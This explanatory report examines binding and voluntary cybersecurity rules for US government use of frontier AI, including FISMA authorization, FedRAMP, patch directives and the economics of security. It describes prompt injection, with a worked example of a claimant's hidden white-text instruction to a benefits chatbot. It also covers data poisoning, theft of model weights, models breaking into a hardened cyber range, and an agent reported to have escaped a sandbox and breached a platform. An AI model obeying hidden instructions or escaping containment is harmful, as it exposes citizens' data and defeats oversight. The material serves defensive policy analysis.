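# Mandatory cybersecurity rules and voluntary frameworks for government use of frontier AI

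## What is a government deciding when it sets security terms for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models can analyse text and write both prose and software. When connected to other programs, they can also work as agents, carrying out the steps toward a goal with little supervision. Government departments buy access to them to summarise documents, answer questions from the public, write code and search for weaknesses in their own networks. Each purchase raises security questions, such as who may see the data that staff enter, how quickly the supplier must repair a fault, and whether anybody must test the model first. Legislatures settle some of these questions in statutes, senior officials settle others in orders to departments, and buyers settle many in contracts. Published advice covers the rest, and suppliers and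 departments can choose whether to follow it.

Fast progress complicates any rule about frontier AI, because abilities limited to this year's leading models may well appear next year in models that anybody can download. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose files anybody can download. On cyberattack skills, recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the larger jumps that closed models made during 2026.

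US policy also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model". It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the label to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a model can be a frontier model in the ordinary sense without being "covered". Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but there is no matching provision for an agency that only wants to buy the model.

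### Three security problems

People who talk about "AI security" often run together three problems, and each calls for different remedies from different people.

One risk is an attack on a deployed system, meaning a model that an agency already uses. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a scanned letter, and the model follows them as though its user had typed them. Data leakage may need no attacker. A chatbot may repeat one citizen's record to another, or the supplier may store the questions that staff ask and later train a model on them. Poisoned components are training data, model files or software libraries that somebody tampered with before the agency received the product. AISI reported in October 2025, from work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that poisoning training data may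 be easier than researchers had believed. The agency and its supplier can apply most of the remedies for these risks, since they choose what the model can read and do.

Even perfect security for an agency's chatbot would not prevent theft of the model, because its weights sit on the developer's systems or its cloud provider's. The weights are a very large file of numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies that file can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and escape the developer's monitoring. Governments can also become responsible for preventing theft. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered frontier model before other trusted partners get it, and makes that access subject to cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider-risk requirements.

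The last problem is the harm that a capable model or agent does to other people's systems. A criminal or hostile state may direct the model or agent, or an agent may overstep its task without being directed to. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case of the latter, the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, shows how far this capability has come. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers stage attacks. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps,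 and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The defences included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and protective software on the machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no weak path for a model to find. Each model started on one machine with no login credentials and had to work out for itself how to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator.

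OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's range. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." As recently as April, the best result AISI had found was by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

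There are limits on what one can infer from this. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. The testers had also turned off one set of Windows protections that clashed with their simulation. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work their way to. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers, who describe this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". An earlier test of GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none in the top tier, "Elite".

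In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The simulated network may have been better defended than many real ones. The test therefore seems to be weak evidence of the risk to a well-staffed defence ministry and much stronger evidence of the risk to a neglected departmental network.

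AISI switched off the model's safeguards, so its result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the model but a fairly good one to what a thief with the weights could do. The second problem therefore adds to the third. Governments also face this danger whether or not they buy any AI. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack in late November 2026 that disrupted some online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described it as "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The government has not identified the tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that his assessment is not a finished forensic finding. The department reported no evidence so far of lost customer data. The NCSC's view of AI-assisted attacks in general is that the weaknesses were old and that the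 change was in the attackers' speed, persistence and low cost. No clause in a chatbot contract would have helped with any of that, though quick patching and fewer exposed systems might have.

### How binding is a rule?

Most security rules fall somewhere between fully mandatory and fully voluntary. Where a rule falls depends on whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if it is not met. A rule can bind the agency that uses the model, the supplier that sells the service, or the developer that trained the model. The supplier and developer can be different companies, for instance when an agency uses a model through a cloud provider.

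Binding Operational Directive 26-04 shows that a rule can be mandatory and still cover only some systems and organizations. CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, issued it on June 10, 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* calls such a directive "a compulsory direction" to federal agencies, which are legally required to comply. It does not cover national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that it applies to contractors only if their contracts say so. The directive requires agencies to fix software vulnerabilities by deadlines that depend on the risk. The shortest deadline, three days, applies when a flaw is in a publicly exposed system and attackers already exploit it, can automate the attack and can use it to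 take full control of the system.

So far this looks like a strict rule, but the answers to the other two questions are softer. CISA reports on progress each year to the homeland security secretary, the White House budget office and the national cyber director, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) relays doubts about who would check that agencies make genuine risk assessments, given the cuts at CISA. As for failure, the 2021 directive that this one builds on made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

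The strictest repair times are only advisory. CISA's implementation guidance recommends applying critical patches within 24 hours of a flaw's appearance on the agency's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. American agencies are legally required to meet the three-day deadline.

A single policy can have both voluntary and mandatory parts. Executive Order 14409 is usually described as voluntary, and it bars the use of its frontier-model section to create any licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. "You can decline the program," wrote Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). But the NSA decides whether to label a model "covered" based on a classified benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest.

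The table applies the four questions to six common US instruments as they stood on December 5, 2026. FISMA, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, is the main law on the security of US government systems. An OMB memorandum is an instruction to agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a security requirement, with no outside check of that claim.

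| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a failure | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (FISMA) | Heads of agencies | Protection of agency systems in proportion to risk | Inspectors general, OMB, Congress | Critical reports and questions from Congress; no fine | Binding until Congress changes it |
| OMB memorandum | Agencies | Whatever steps OMB lists, such as conditions for buying AI | OMB | Pressure through budget and management reviews | Binding inside the executive branch; a later memorandum can undo it |
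| Binding Operational Directive | Federal civilian agencies | Specific actions by set dates | CISA | A report to senior officials; no fine | Binding, with mild consequences |
| Contract clause | The supplier that signed | Whatever the two sides agreed | The agency, or an assessor it names | Withheld payment, termination or a lawsuit | Binding, for one supplier and one contract |
| Attestation | The supplier that signs | A true statement about its own security | Usually nobody in advance | A lost sale if the buyer insists on one; legal liability for a knowing lie | In between: optional until a buyer demands it |
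| Technical guideline | Nobody, by itself | Recommended practices | The organisation that adopts it | Nothing | Voluntary until another instrument makes it compulsory |

The rows are ordered by legal authority. Ranking them by consequences would give a different order, because a supplier that breaks a contract clause can lose money, while an agency that breaks a statute mostly faces criticism. The rows also interact, because a guideline becomes compulsory for a supplier once a contract incorporates it.

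### A chatbot with access to case files

Suppose a US civilian agency that pays benefits wants a frontier chatbot for its caseworkers. The chatbot would summarise claims, find earlier decisions and draft letters, so it would need access to the case files.

The agency first chooses a model. Executive Order 14409 makes government testing before release optional, so the developer may not have allowed it. The agency can still make test results a condition of bidding, which would bind every company that wants the contract but not the rest of the industry.

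Before caseworkers log in, a named official must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the system's security risk on the agency's behalf. The authorization is mandatory, but the official has considerable discretion over how much risk to accept.

Next, the agency can use the contract to make its preferences binding. It can forbid the supplier to train on case files, limit how long the supplier keeps caseworkers' questions, and set a deadline for reporting a breach. Otherwise the agency depends on the supplier's published policies, which the supplier may be free to change. OMB can also order the agency to include certain terms. The agency could ask how the developer protects the model's weights, but a single buyer probably has little influence over how a developer runs its laboratories.

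Somebody also has to connect the chatbot to the files and decide which ones it can open. A claimant could upload a letter with a line of white text on a white page, telling the chatbot to list everyone else who claims from the same address. This might work if the chatbot can open every file, but not if it can open only the file on the caseworker's screen. Security guidelines have long recommended giving any program the least access it needs, but this is optional until the agency writes it into the system's security plan or the supplier's contract.

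A related decision is what the chatbot may do without approval, such as whether it may only draft a letter or may also send it or change a payment. The agency can require a caseworker to approve each action, and OMB could require this of all agencies. If neither does, the product's design determines what the chatbot can do on its own. This decision matters more as models improve. In Zero Energy, the models started without any login credentials, but an assistant inside a benefits agency has working access from its first day, and so does anyone who hijacks it.

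Directive 26-04 requires agencies to repair software flaws in running systems on time, but an agency cannot patch a cloud service that its supplier runs. FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result, fills part of this gap. In a June 16 notice, FedRAMP (2026) made its own matching rules on finding and repairing vulnerabilities mandatory by December 7, 2026, the same day the agencies' 180 days to meet the new deadlines run out. Cloud suppliers that want to stay in the program must therefore repair flaws on time too. This duty fits ordinary software best, because the directive's deadlines depend on whether a flaw appears, under its public identification number, in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A faulty file-access library can get such a number, but a model's general tendency to obey instructions hidden in a letter usually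 will not, so any deadline for reducing that tendency has to come from the contract.

Finally, the supplier will replace the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra passed every completed one, so a new version behind the same chat window can be much more effective if somebody turns it against the network. An agency that wants notice of the change, a new test, or the right to keep the old version for a while needs to ask for it before signing the contract.

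## When does a binding rule work better than a voluntary one?

A benefits agency that wants a frontier chatbot can write most of its security terms into its own contract. Before a government makes such terms compulsory for every agency, it has to judge whether agencies and suppliers would choose about as much security as the public needs without a rule. Economists who study computer security have long doubted that they would, though critics of regulation doubt that the officials who write rules would choose any better.

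### Why agencies and suppliers may choose too little security

Systems tend to fail when the people guarding them are not the people who suffer from the failure. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), illustrate this with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was cheating or give the money back. British banks generally got away with insisting that their machines were secure. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

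Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. If the benefits chatbot leaks case files, the claimants face fraud and embarrassment, while the agency and its supplier pay for the clean-up and get some bad press. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about people misjudged by an AI system, who bear the consequences and may never learn why. In *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore gives the example of infrastructure companies that connected their control systems to the internet. This brought the companies measurable short-term savings, but much of the added risk fell on everyone who depended on them.

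Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, works out how far a firm in this position overshoots. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it, and wider deployment makes a breach both likelier and more damaging. When possible losses are large enough to make some defence worthwhile, the firm's best level of deployment is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organisation is to use it, and λ is how much a breach costs the firm. To find the best level for society, Choi multiplies λ by (1 + e), where e is the loss to outsiders for every dollar the firm loses. With Choi's illustrative values for financial services (θ = 2, μ = 2, λ = 1.25), the firm deploys at a level of 1.84, compared with 4 if there were no security risk. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does (e = 1), the formula puts society's best level at about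 0.53. So the firm holds back because of the risk and still deploys too much. The levels have no real-world unit, and the result rests on an assumption that organisations give more capable systems broader access than their controls can contain.

Agencies also have trouble judging the security of what they buy. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Suppose a market has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on the market and the price falls toward $1,000. Similarly, an agency that tries out a chatbot can judge its letters and its speed, but can't easily find out how many of the developer's employees can copy the weights. Even the developer may not know how easily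 a hidden instruction could hijack the model. A supplier therefore gets little reward for spending heavily on security.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an independent audit helps because it is hard to fake. Suppliers could buy audits voluntarily, but voluntary certificates can attract dubious companies, which have more reason to buy them. Anderson and Moore report researcher Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of the sites that one large vendor had certified. Ordinary companies may also shop around for the easiest assessor. A compulsory audit removes the self-selection because every supplier must have one, but it doesn't stop suppliers from shopping around if they can still choose and pay their own assessors.

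Another argument for a common floor is that it stops suppliers from competing by cutting security. If two companies bid for the chatbot contract and one saves $1 million by skipping outside tests, it can offer a lower price, and the agency will not see the difference in security. The strength of this pressure depends on who pays for failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties, and know how much the supplier has already invested in safety. Competition among the firms then raises safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The supplier may still underinvest, because it pays for safety before it negotiates its fees and so captures only part of the benefit.

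Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Still, it suggests that safety is harder to achieve in government than in the private market. A benefits agency has no rivals that could take its claimants, so it lacks the competitive pressure that raises safety in the model, while the supplier's incentive is still weak.

Whether a minimum standard helps also depends on how one organisation's security affects the others. Anderson and Moore compare computer security with the defence of a medieval city. The city's survival depends on the laziest family if each family guards a stretch of the wall, but on the best fighter if a champion defends it in single combat. Agencies that share a network are like the families on the wall, so a minimum standard for all of them makes sense. Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used model is more like single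 combat, because one excellent team can find it for everyone. Requiring every agency to run its own tests for such flaws would add cost and probably little security.

### How a rule can make things worse

To write detailed rules for AI, officials have to know the right details in advance, and developers usually know more than officials do. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. Developers could obey it and still build a system that discriminates through zip codes, and the ban might even prevent them from checking for the problem. A security rule could fail in the same way. If it required every chatbot to block a fixed list of attack phrases, attackers would reword their attacks and suppliers would still have to pay to maintain the list. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists static compliance criteria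 as one of three weaknesses that recur in AI rules across jurisdictions. The objection is weaker against a rule that sets a deadline or a result, such as a duty to repair an exploited flaw within three days, because that duty does not go out of date when the software changes.

Critics also argue that checklists displace real security work. The White House budget office (OMB) gave this reason for cancelling M-22-18, a 2022 memorandum on how software producers show agencies that they develop software securely. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), dated January 23, says the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the resulting attestation form, but OMB no longer requires them to. The 2026 national cyber strategy similarly promises to avoid "costly checklist[s]", according to the law firm Davis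 Wright Tremaine (2026), whereas the 2023 strategy had called for more privacy and cybersecurity law.

OMB's argument is plausible because paperwork takes up time that a security team could spend on security. But OMB gave no figures for the hours lost or the work that agencies neglected. Some routine items also belong on a checklist, such as the old weaknesses that the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks exploit.

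Fixed costs are a third worry. An audit that costs $1 million adds 2% to the cost of a $50 million contract and 50% to the cost of a $2 million one, so a small supplier may stop bidding, leaving the agency with fewer choices. Tsoy's model partly supports this. A minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits, which may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The model has only one supplier, so it cannot show that small ones would leave first. The cost also depends on how the government organises the checks. Ten agencies with ten different questionnaires could cost a small company more than one compulsory assessment that all ten accept, which is the idea behind FedRAMP. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats compulsory audits of AI developers as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak, but says they could burden innovators without a matching gain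 in safety.

### Rules about planning, and enforcement that escalates

Much of this criticism targets rules that dictate details, but governments can write other kinds. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule dictates what the organisation does, for instance that a chatbot may open only the file on the caseworker's screen. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum share of planted attacks that may succeed in a test, and leaves the method to the supplier. A management-based rule applies to planning, and requires the supplier to work out how attackers could hijack its product, choose its own countermeasures, check that they work and keep records that an inspector can read.

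Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on how much the companies differ and how easily officials can measure results. If companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, officials can find a good method and require it. If officials can measure results easily, they can require results. Management-based rules are most justified when officials can do neither, because the companies then know far more than officials about their own risks. Frontier AI seems to fit that description, since the products change every few months and nobody can count undetected breaches. Some things are easy to measure, though, such as how long a supplier takes to repair a known flaw, and a deadline is simpler for those.

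American meat inspection shows how the approach works. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, and could learn little about microbes that way. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where they could prevent contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and record what they did when a reading fell outside the limit. The plants choose their own limits and need no approval in advance, but inspectors can read the records and take samples.

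The main weakness of requiring companies to write plans is that they may not carry them out. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to write plans for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but companies did not have to follow the plans, and the public could not read them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies will probably not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them take the public's goals seriously. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the results of such strategies too small or unreliable for them to be the main means of environmental protection. Coglianese and Crum, who favour the approach for AI, cite falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness where governments used it, but say that good results are never guaranteed. They would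 add specific rules where the right answer is already obvious. For the benefits chatbot, that could mean requiring a risk plan and banning training with case files outright.

Responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is a way for officials to enforce any kind of rule through a mix of persuasion and sanctions. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, officials advise and persuade, and most cases should end there. A company that refuses to cooperate gets a warning, then a fine, and at the narrow top it loses its licence. Officials step back down when the company starts to cooperate, an approach that Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, call "tit for tat". Persuasion tends to work better when the company knows that sanctions may follow.

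In government AI, the harshest penalty, at the top of the pyramid, might be removal from the federal market. An agency whose caseworkers rely on one chatbot may be unwilling to impose it, and the supplier will know that. The frontier-model review under Executive Order 14409 has no comparable last resort because it cannot lead to licensing. Escalating penalties also requires inspectors with time to learn how each company behaves. Baldwin and Black discuss a government department that deployed its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections. After the cuts at CISA, it is similarly unclear whether anyone would be available to escalate.

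### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, an agency wants to use a chatbot for three years. Each year there is a 6% chance of a breach that costs $200 million, so the expected loss is 3 × 6% × $200 million, or $36 million. Independent verification before launch would halve the chance of a breach, reducing the expected loss by $18 million. It would cost $1 million in compliance work, plus $2 million for every month it delays the launch, because staff would go without the chatbot's help. The agency bears only half the loss from a breach, and claimants and other outsiders bear the rest, so the agency counts a saving of only $9 million.

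| Delay | Cost of verifying | Net result for society | Net result for the agency | What happens without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $5 million | Gain of $13 million | Gain of $4 million | The agency verifies anyway |
| 5 months | $11 million | Gain of $7 million | Loss of $2 million | The agency skips a check worth having |
| 12 months | $25 million | Loss of $7 million | Loss of $16 million | The agency rightly skips the check |

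Verification benefits society if the delay is shorter than 8.5 months, but it benefits the agency only if the delay is shorter than 4 months. A binding rule therefore works better than a voluntary framework only when the delay is between 4 and 8.5 months. A voluntary framework would do as well for shorter delays, and a binding rule does harm for longer ones. The speed of the check matters more here than whether it is mandatory. Cutting the delay from 12 months to 2 turns a $7 million loss for society into a $13 million gain, while making a 5-month check compulsory gains $7 million. Congress has accepted the general logic for defence by requiring the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI when it sets security requirements for suppliers.

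The most doubtful assumption may be that the agency bears the whole cost of delay, since claimants who wait longer bear some of it. If the agency bore only half of the cost of delay too, it would verify voluntarily whenever the delay was under 8 months, which is close to the best threshold for society. If it bore only a quarter, it would accept delays of up to 16 months, including the 12-month check that costs the public more than it saves. Officials who are blamed for breaches but not for slowness may well be in that position, and a binding rule would only make them slower.

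It is also a guess that verification would halve the chance of a breach. If it cut the chance by only a tenth, it would save $3.6 million and fail the test even at 2 months. The benefit would also shrink if the supplier replaced the model after a year and nobody tested the new one. But several agencies could share one verification and split its cost.

The model also uses an average loss, which obscures the risk that one flaw in a popular AI model exposes many agencies at once. A government might reasonably pay more than $18 million to avoid that. The model also omits the bidders who drop out and the security that AI can provide. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that slow adoption by defenders can leave vulnerabilities undiscovered and unpatched while attackers move ahead, so delaying a tool that finds flaws could cause breaches. Finally, the example treats the chatbot's reach as fixed,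 but Choi finds that a firm whose controls limit the damage from a breach will deploy AI more widely, which brings more benefit and more exposure.

### How the NIST Cybersecurity Framework became compulsory

Governments can also begin with voluntary guidance and make it binding later. The Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, went from voluntary to binding in just over three years.

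President Obama ordered the Cybersecurity Framework on February 12, 2013, in Executive Order 13636, to help critical infrastructure operators manage cyber risk. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* explains that NIST got the job because it was a non-regulatory agency and an unbiased source of technical practice. NIST asked industry which standards companies already used, received more than 270 responses and held five workshops. The guidance had to be flexible, cost-effective and technology-neutral, which met several of the usual objections to rules in advance. NIST published version 1.0 as voluntary guidance on February 12, 2014.

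Pressure to adopt the NIST framework soon came from outside government. According to Dark Reading's *5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, the research firm Gartner reported the next year that more than 30% of US organisations were using it, and cyber insurers came close to making it a condition of cover. Companies that needed insurance may have found it hard to refuse the framework, even though it was voluntary.

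Federal agencies already had security duties under FISMA, but the Obama administration had not explicitly directed them to use the framework, as the Congressional Research Service noted. President Trump did so on May 11, 2017, with *Executive Order 13800*, which required each agency head to use it "effective immediately". Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, said that agencies would now "practice what we preach", MeriTalk reported.

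The order made the framework binding on agencies without changing its content. Within 90 days, each agency head had to send the Department of Homeland Security and OMB a report listing the risks the agency had reduced, the risks it had accepted, including unrepaired vulnerabilities, and its plan for implementing the framework. The two offices then had to judge whether those choices were good enough for the government as a whole. OMB had 60 days from receiving the reports to send the president that judgment and a plan to fix any shortfall. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this was a management-based rule. An agency head could leave a flaw unrepaired but had to record the decision and submit it for review.

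The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had to apply the order to national security systems only as far as was "feasible and appropriate", and had to justify any departures. Officials could classify the agencies' reports, and the order gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. The order did not require companies outside government to use the framework.

Agencies had to use the 2014 framework "or any successor document", so NIST could change their obligations by publishing a new version. NIST had been chosen to write the framework, though, partly because it was not a regulator.

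## Which security rules apply when a US civilian agency deploys a frontier model?

The 2017 order requires a benefits agency to manage its cyber risk with NIST's framework, but the framework is too general to determine whether caseworkers may log in to a new chatbot. The agency decides that through a more detailed process under FISMA, which has the same steps for a frontier model as for a payroll database. AI-specific terms apply to the supplier mostly through the contract. Two White House memoranda require some of these terms. Since October 19, 2026, others have been required by a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements that other agencies use.

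### From FISMA to a signature

Under FISMA, an agency head remains responsible for security when a contractor runs a system for the agency, even if case files are on the supplier's servers. Every year the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security programme. NIST, rather than the statute, sets the technical measures, and civilian agencies must follow its standards for rating systems and choosing protections.

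Staff begin by rating the system. They estimate how much harm would follow if outsiders read the information (confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity) or if staff could not get at it (availability). Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The overall rating is the worst of the three:

impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

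An assistant that reads case files and drafts letters might score moderate on confidentiality, moderate on integrity, and low on availability, since caseworkers could read the files themselves if it went down. That makes it a moderate system. If the agency later let the assistant change payments, an attacker who hijacked it could cut off thousands of people's income, and the integrity score might rise to high. The formula doesn't account for the model's own skill, so replacing the model with one far better at breaking into networks could leave the rating unchanged.

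The rating determines which security controls a system starts with. The controls come from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which lists about a thousand controls and refinements, from door locks to encryption. A system rated low starts with 149, one rated moderate with 287 and one rated high with 370. Letting the assistant change payments could add 83 controls by raising the rating from moderate to high. Staff then tailor the starting set to the system and record their reasons.

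Some of the controls suit a chatbot well. The least-privilege control, for example, would limit the assistant to the file on the caseworker's screen. The input-checking control is much harder to apply. A program can easily verify that a date field contains a date, but no simple check can reliably detect an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter.

Assessors then examine the documents, interview staff and test whether the controls work. For moderate and high systems, they must be independent of the people who run the system. NIST's starting sets of controls include penetration testing, in which testers attack the system, only for high systems. Unless the agency adds that test, a moderate chatbot could therefore go live without anyone having tried to hijack it.

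The last step before launch is the authorization to operate. A senior federal official receives the security plan, the assessors' findings, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses with a repair date for each. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions (such as limiting it to drafting), or refuse. There is no numerical limit on the risk an official may accept, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

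After launch, staff carry out continuous monitoring, which means scanning for flaws, reading logs, retesting some of the controls on a schedule and keeping the list of weaknesses up to date. Many agencies also set authorizations to expire, often after three years, and a significant change to the system can send it back to the official sooner.

### When the supplier runs the model

Agencies use most frontier models as cloud services because the developers do not release the weights. FedRAMP lets agencies share one security assessment of a service instead of each doing its own. An accredited assessor, normally hired by the supplier, checks the service against controls from the NIST catalogue. Under a 2022 statute, agencies may presume that this assessment is adequate. Each agency must still authorize its own use and secure whatever it controls, such as staff accounts and the connection to its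 case files.

FedRAMP approval was slow in 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that AI companies offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for it. The redesigned process, FedRAMP 20x, is meant to speed up decisions. Anthropic's own service, Claude for Government, became generally available on September 30, 2026, with a FedRAMP authorization at the high level, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

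Even a high FedRAMP authorization covers only the supplier's side. None of the controls sets a limit on how often a hidden instruction may hijack the model. The FedRAMP assessor also never sees how a particular agency has connected the chatbot to its files, and the attack by uploaded letter would exploit that connection.

An agency must analyse the security effects of a change to its own systems before making it. In a cloud service, the supplier makes the change, including any replacement of the model, and FedRAMP's rules determine what the agency is told. The notification standard that FedRAMP published in 2025 required no notice for routine maintenance. Suppliers had to tell customers about an "adaptive" change, a modest alteration to the existing service, within ten business days after finishing it. They had to give at least 30 business days' warning of a "transformative" change, which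 alters the service's risk profile or shifts duties to customers. The supplier decided which category applied and could plausibly treat a new model version as adaptive, in which case caseworkers might use it for two weeks before the agency's security staff learned of it.

Most of the old evidence would still be valid after the switch, since a new model does not change the data centre's locks or the encryption, but the agency would need new evidence about the assistant's behaviour. If it had tested the old version with planted letters, it would have to repeat those tests, and it would probably want to recheck which tools the assistant can use. The general process does not specify the tests or how well the model must do, so the agency has to decide both in advance.

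### Faster repairs for faster attackers

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 grew out of Executive Order 14409 on AI, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The next day, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said a directive would set out what agencies had to do to carry out the order, according to Smalley's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. CISA issued the directive a week later. It is compulsory for agencies, although the order is best known for its voluntary programme for AI developers.

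CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and an attack. Once a patch is out, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack organisations that have not installed the patch. Two CISA officials also wrote in a blog post, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, that AI helps both researchers and adversaries find flaws faster, at a time when "defenders are already struggling to keep up."

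The directive revoked two earlier ones, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Directive 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet and set deadlines of 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones. Directive 22-01, from 2021, created the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and generally gave agencies two weeks to repair a newly listed flaw. Neither directive considered the severity of a flaw together with the exposure of the particular machine.

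Agencies now consider four criteria together: public exposure, a listing in that catalogue, how easily an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives. When a flaw meets all four, the agency must repair it within three days and also check whether somebody has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier.

For most flaws the new system is more relaxed. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. In a LinkedIn post reported by CyberScoop, he wrote that he was "dubious" more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA's figures cover only one agency, and the three-day share could grow if AI lets attackers exploit more flaws. The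 deadlines start on December 7, 2026, so as of December 5 there is no record of whether agencies can meet them.

The test of public exposure also fits AI assistants poorly. A caseworkers' chatbot on an internal network may not count as publicly exposed, so the agency could get more time to fix a flaw in it, even though any claimant can send it input by uploading a letter.

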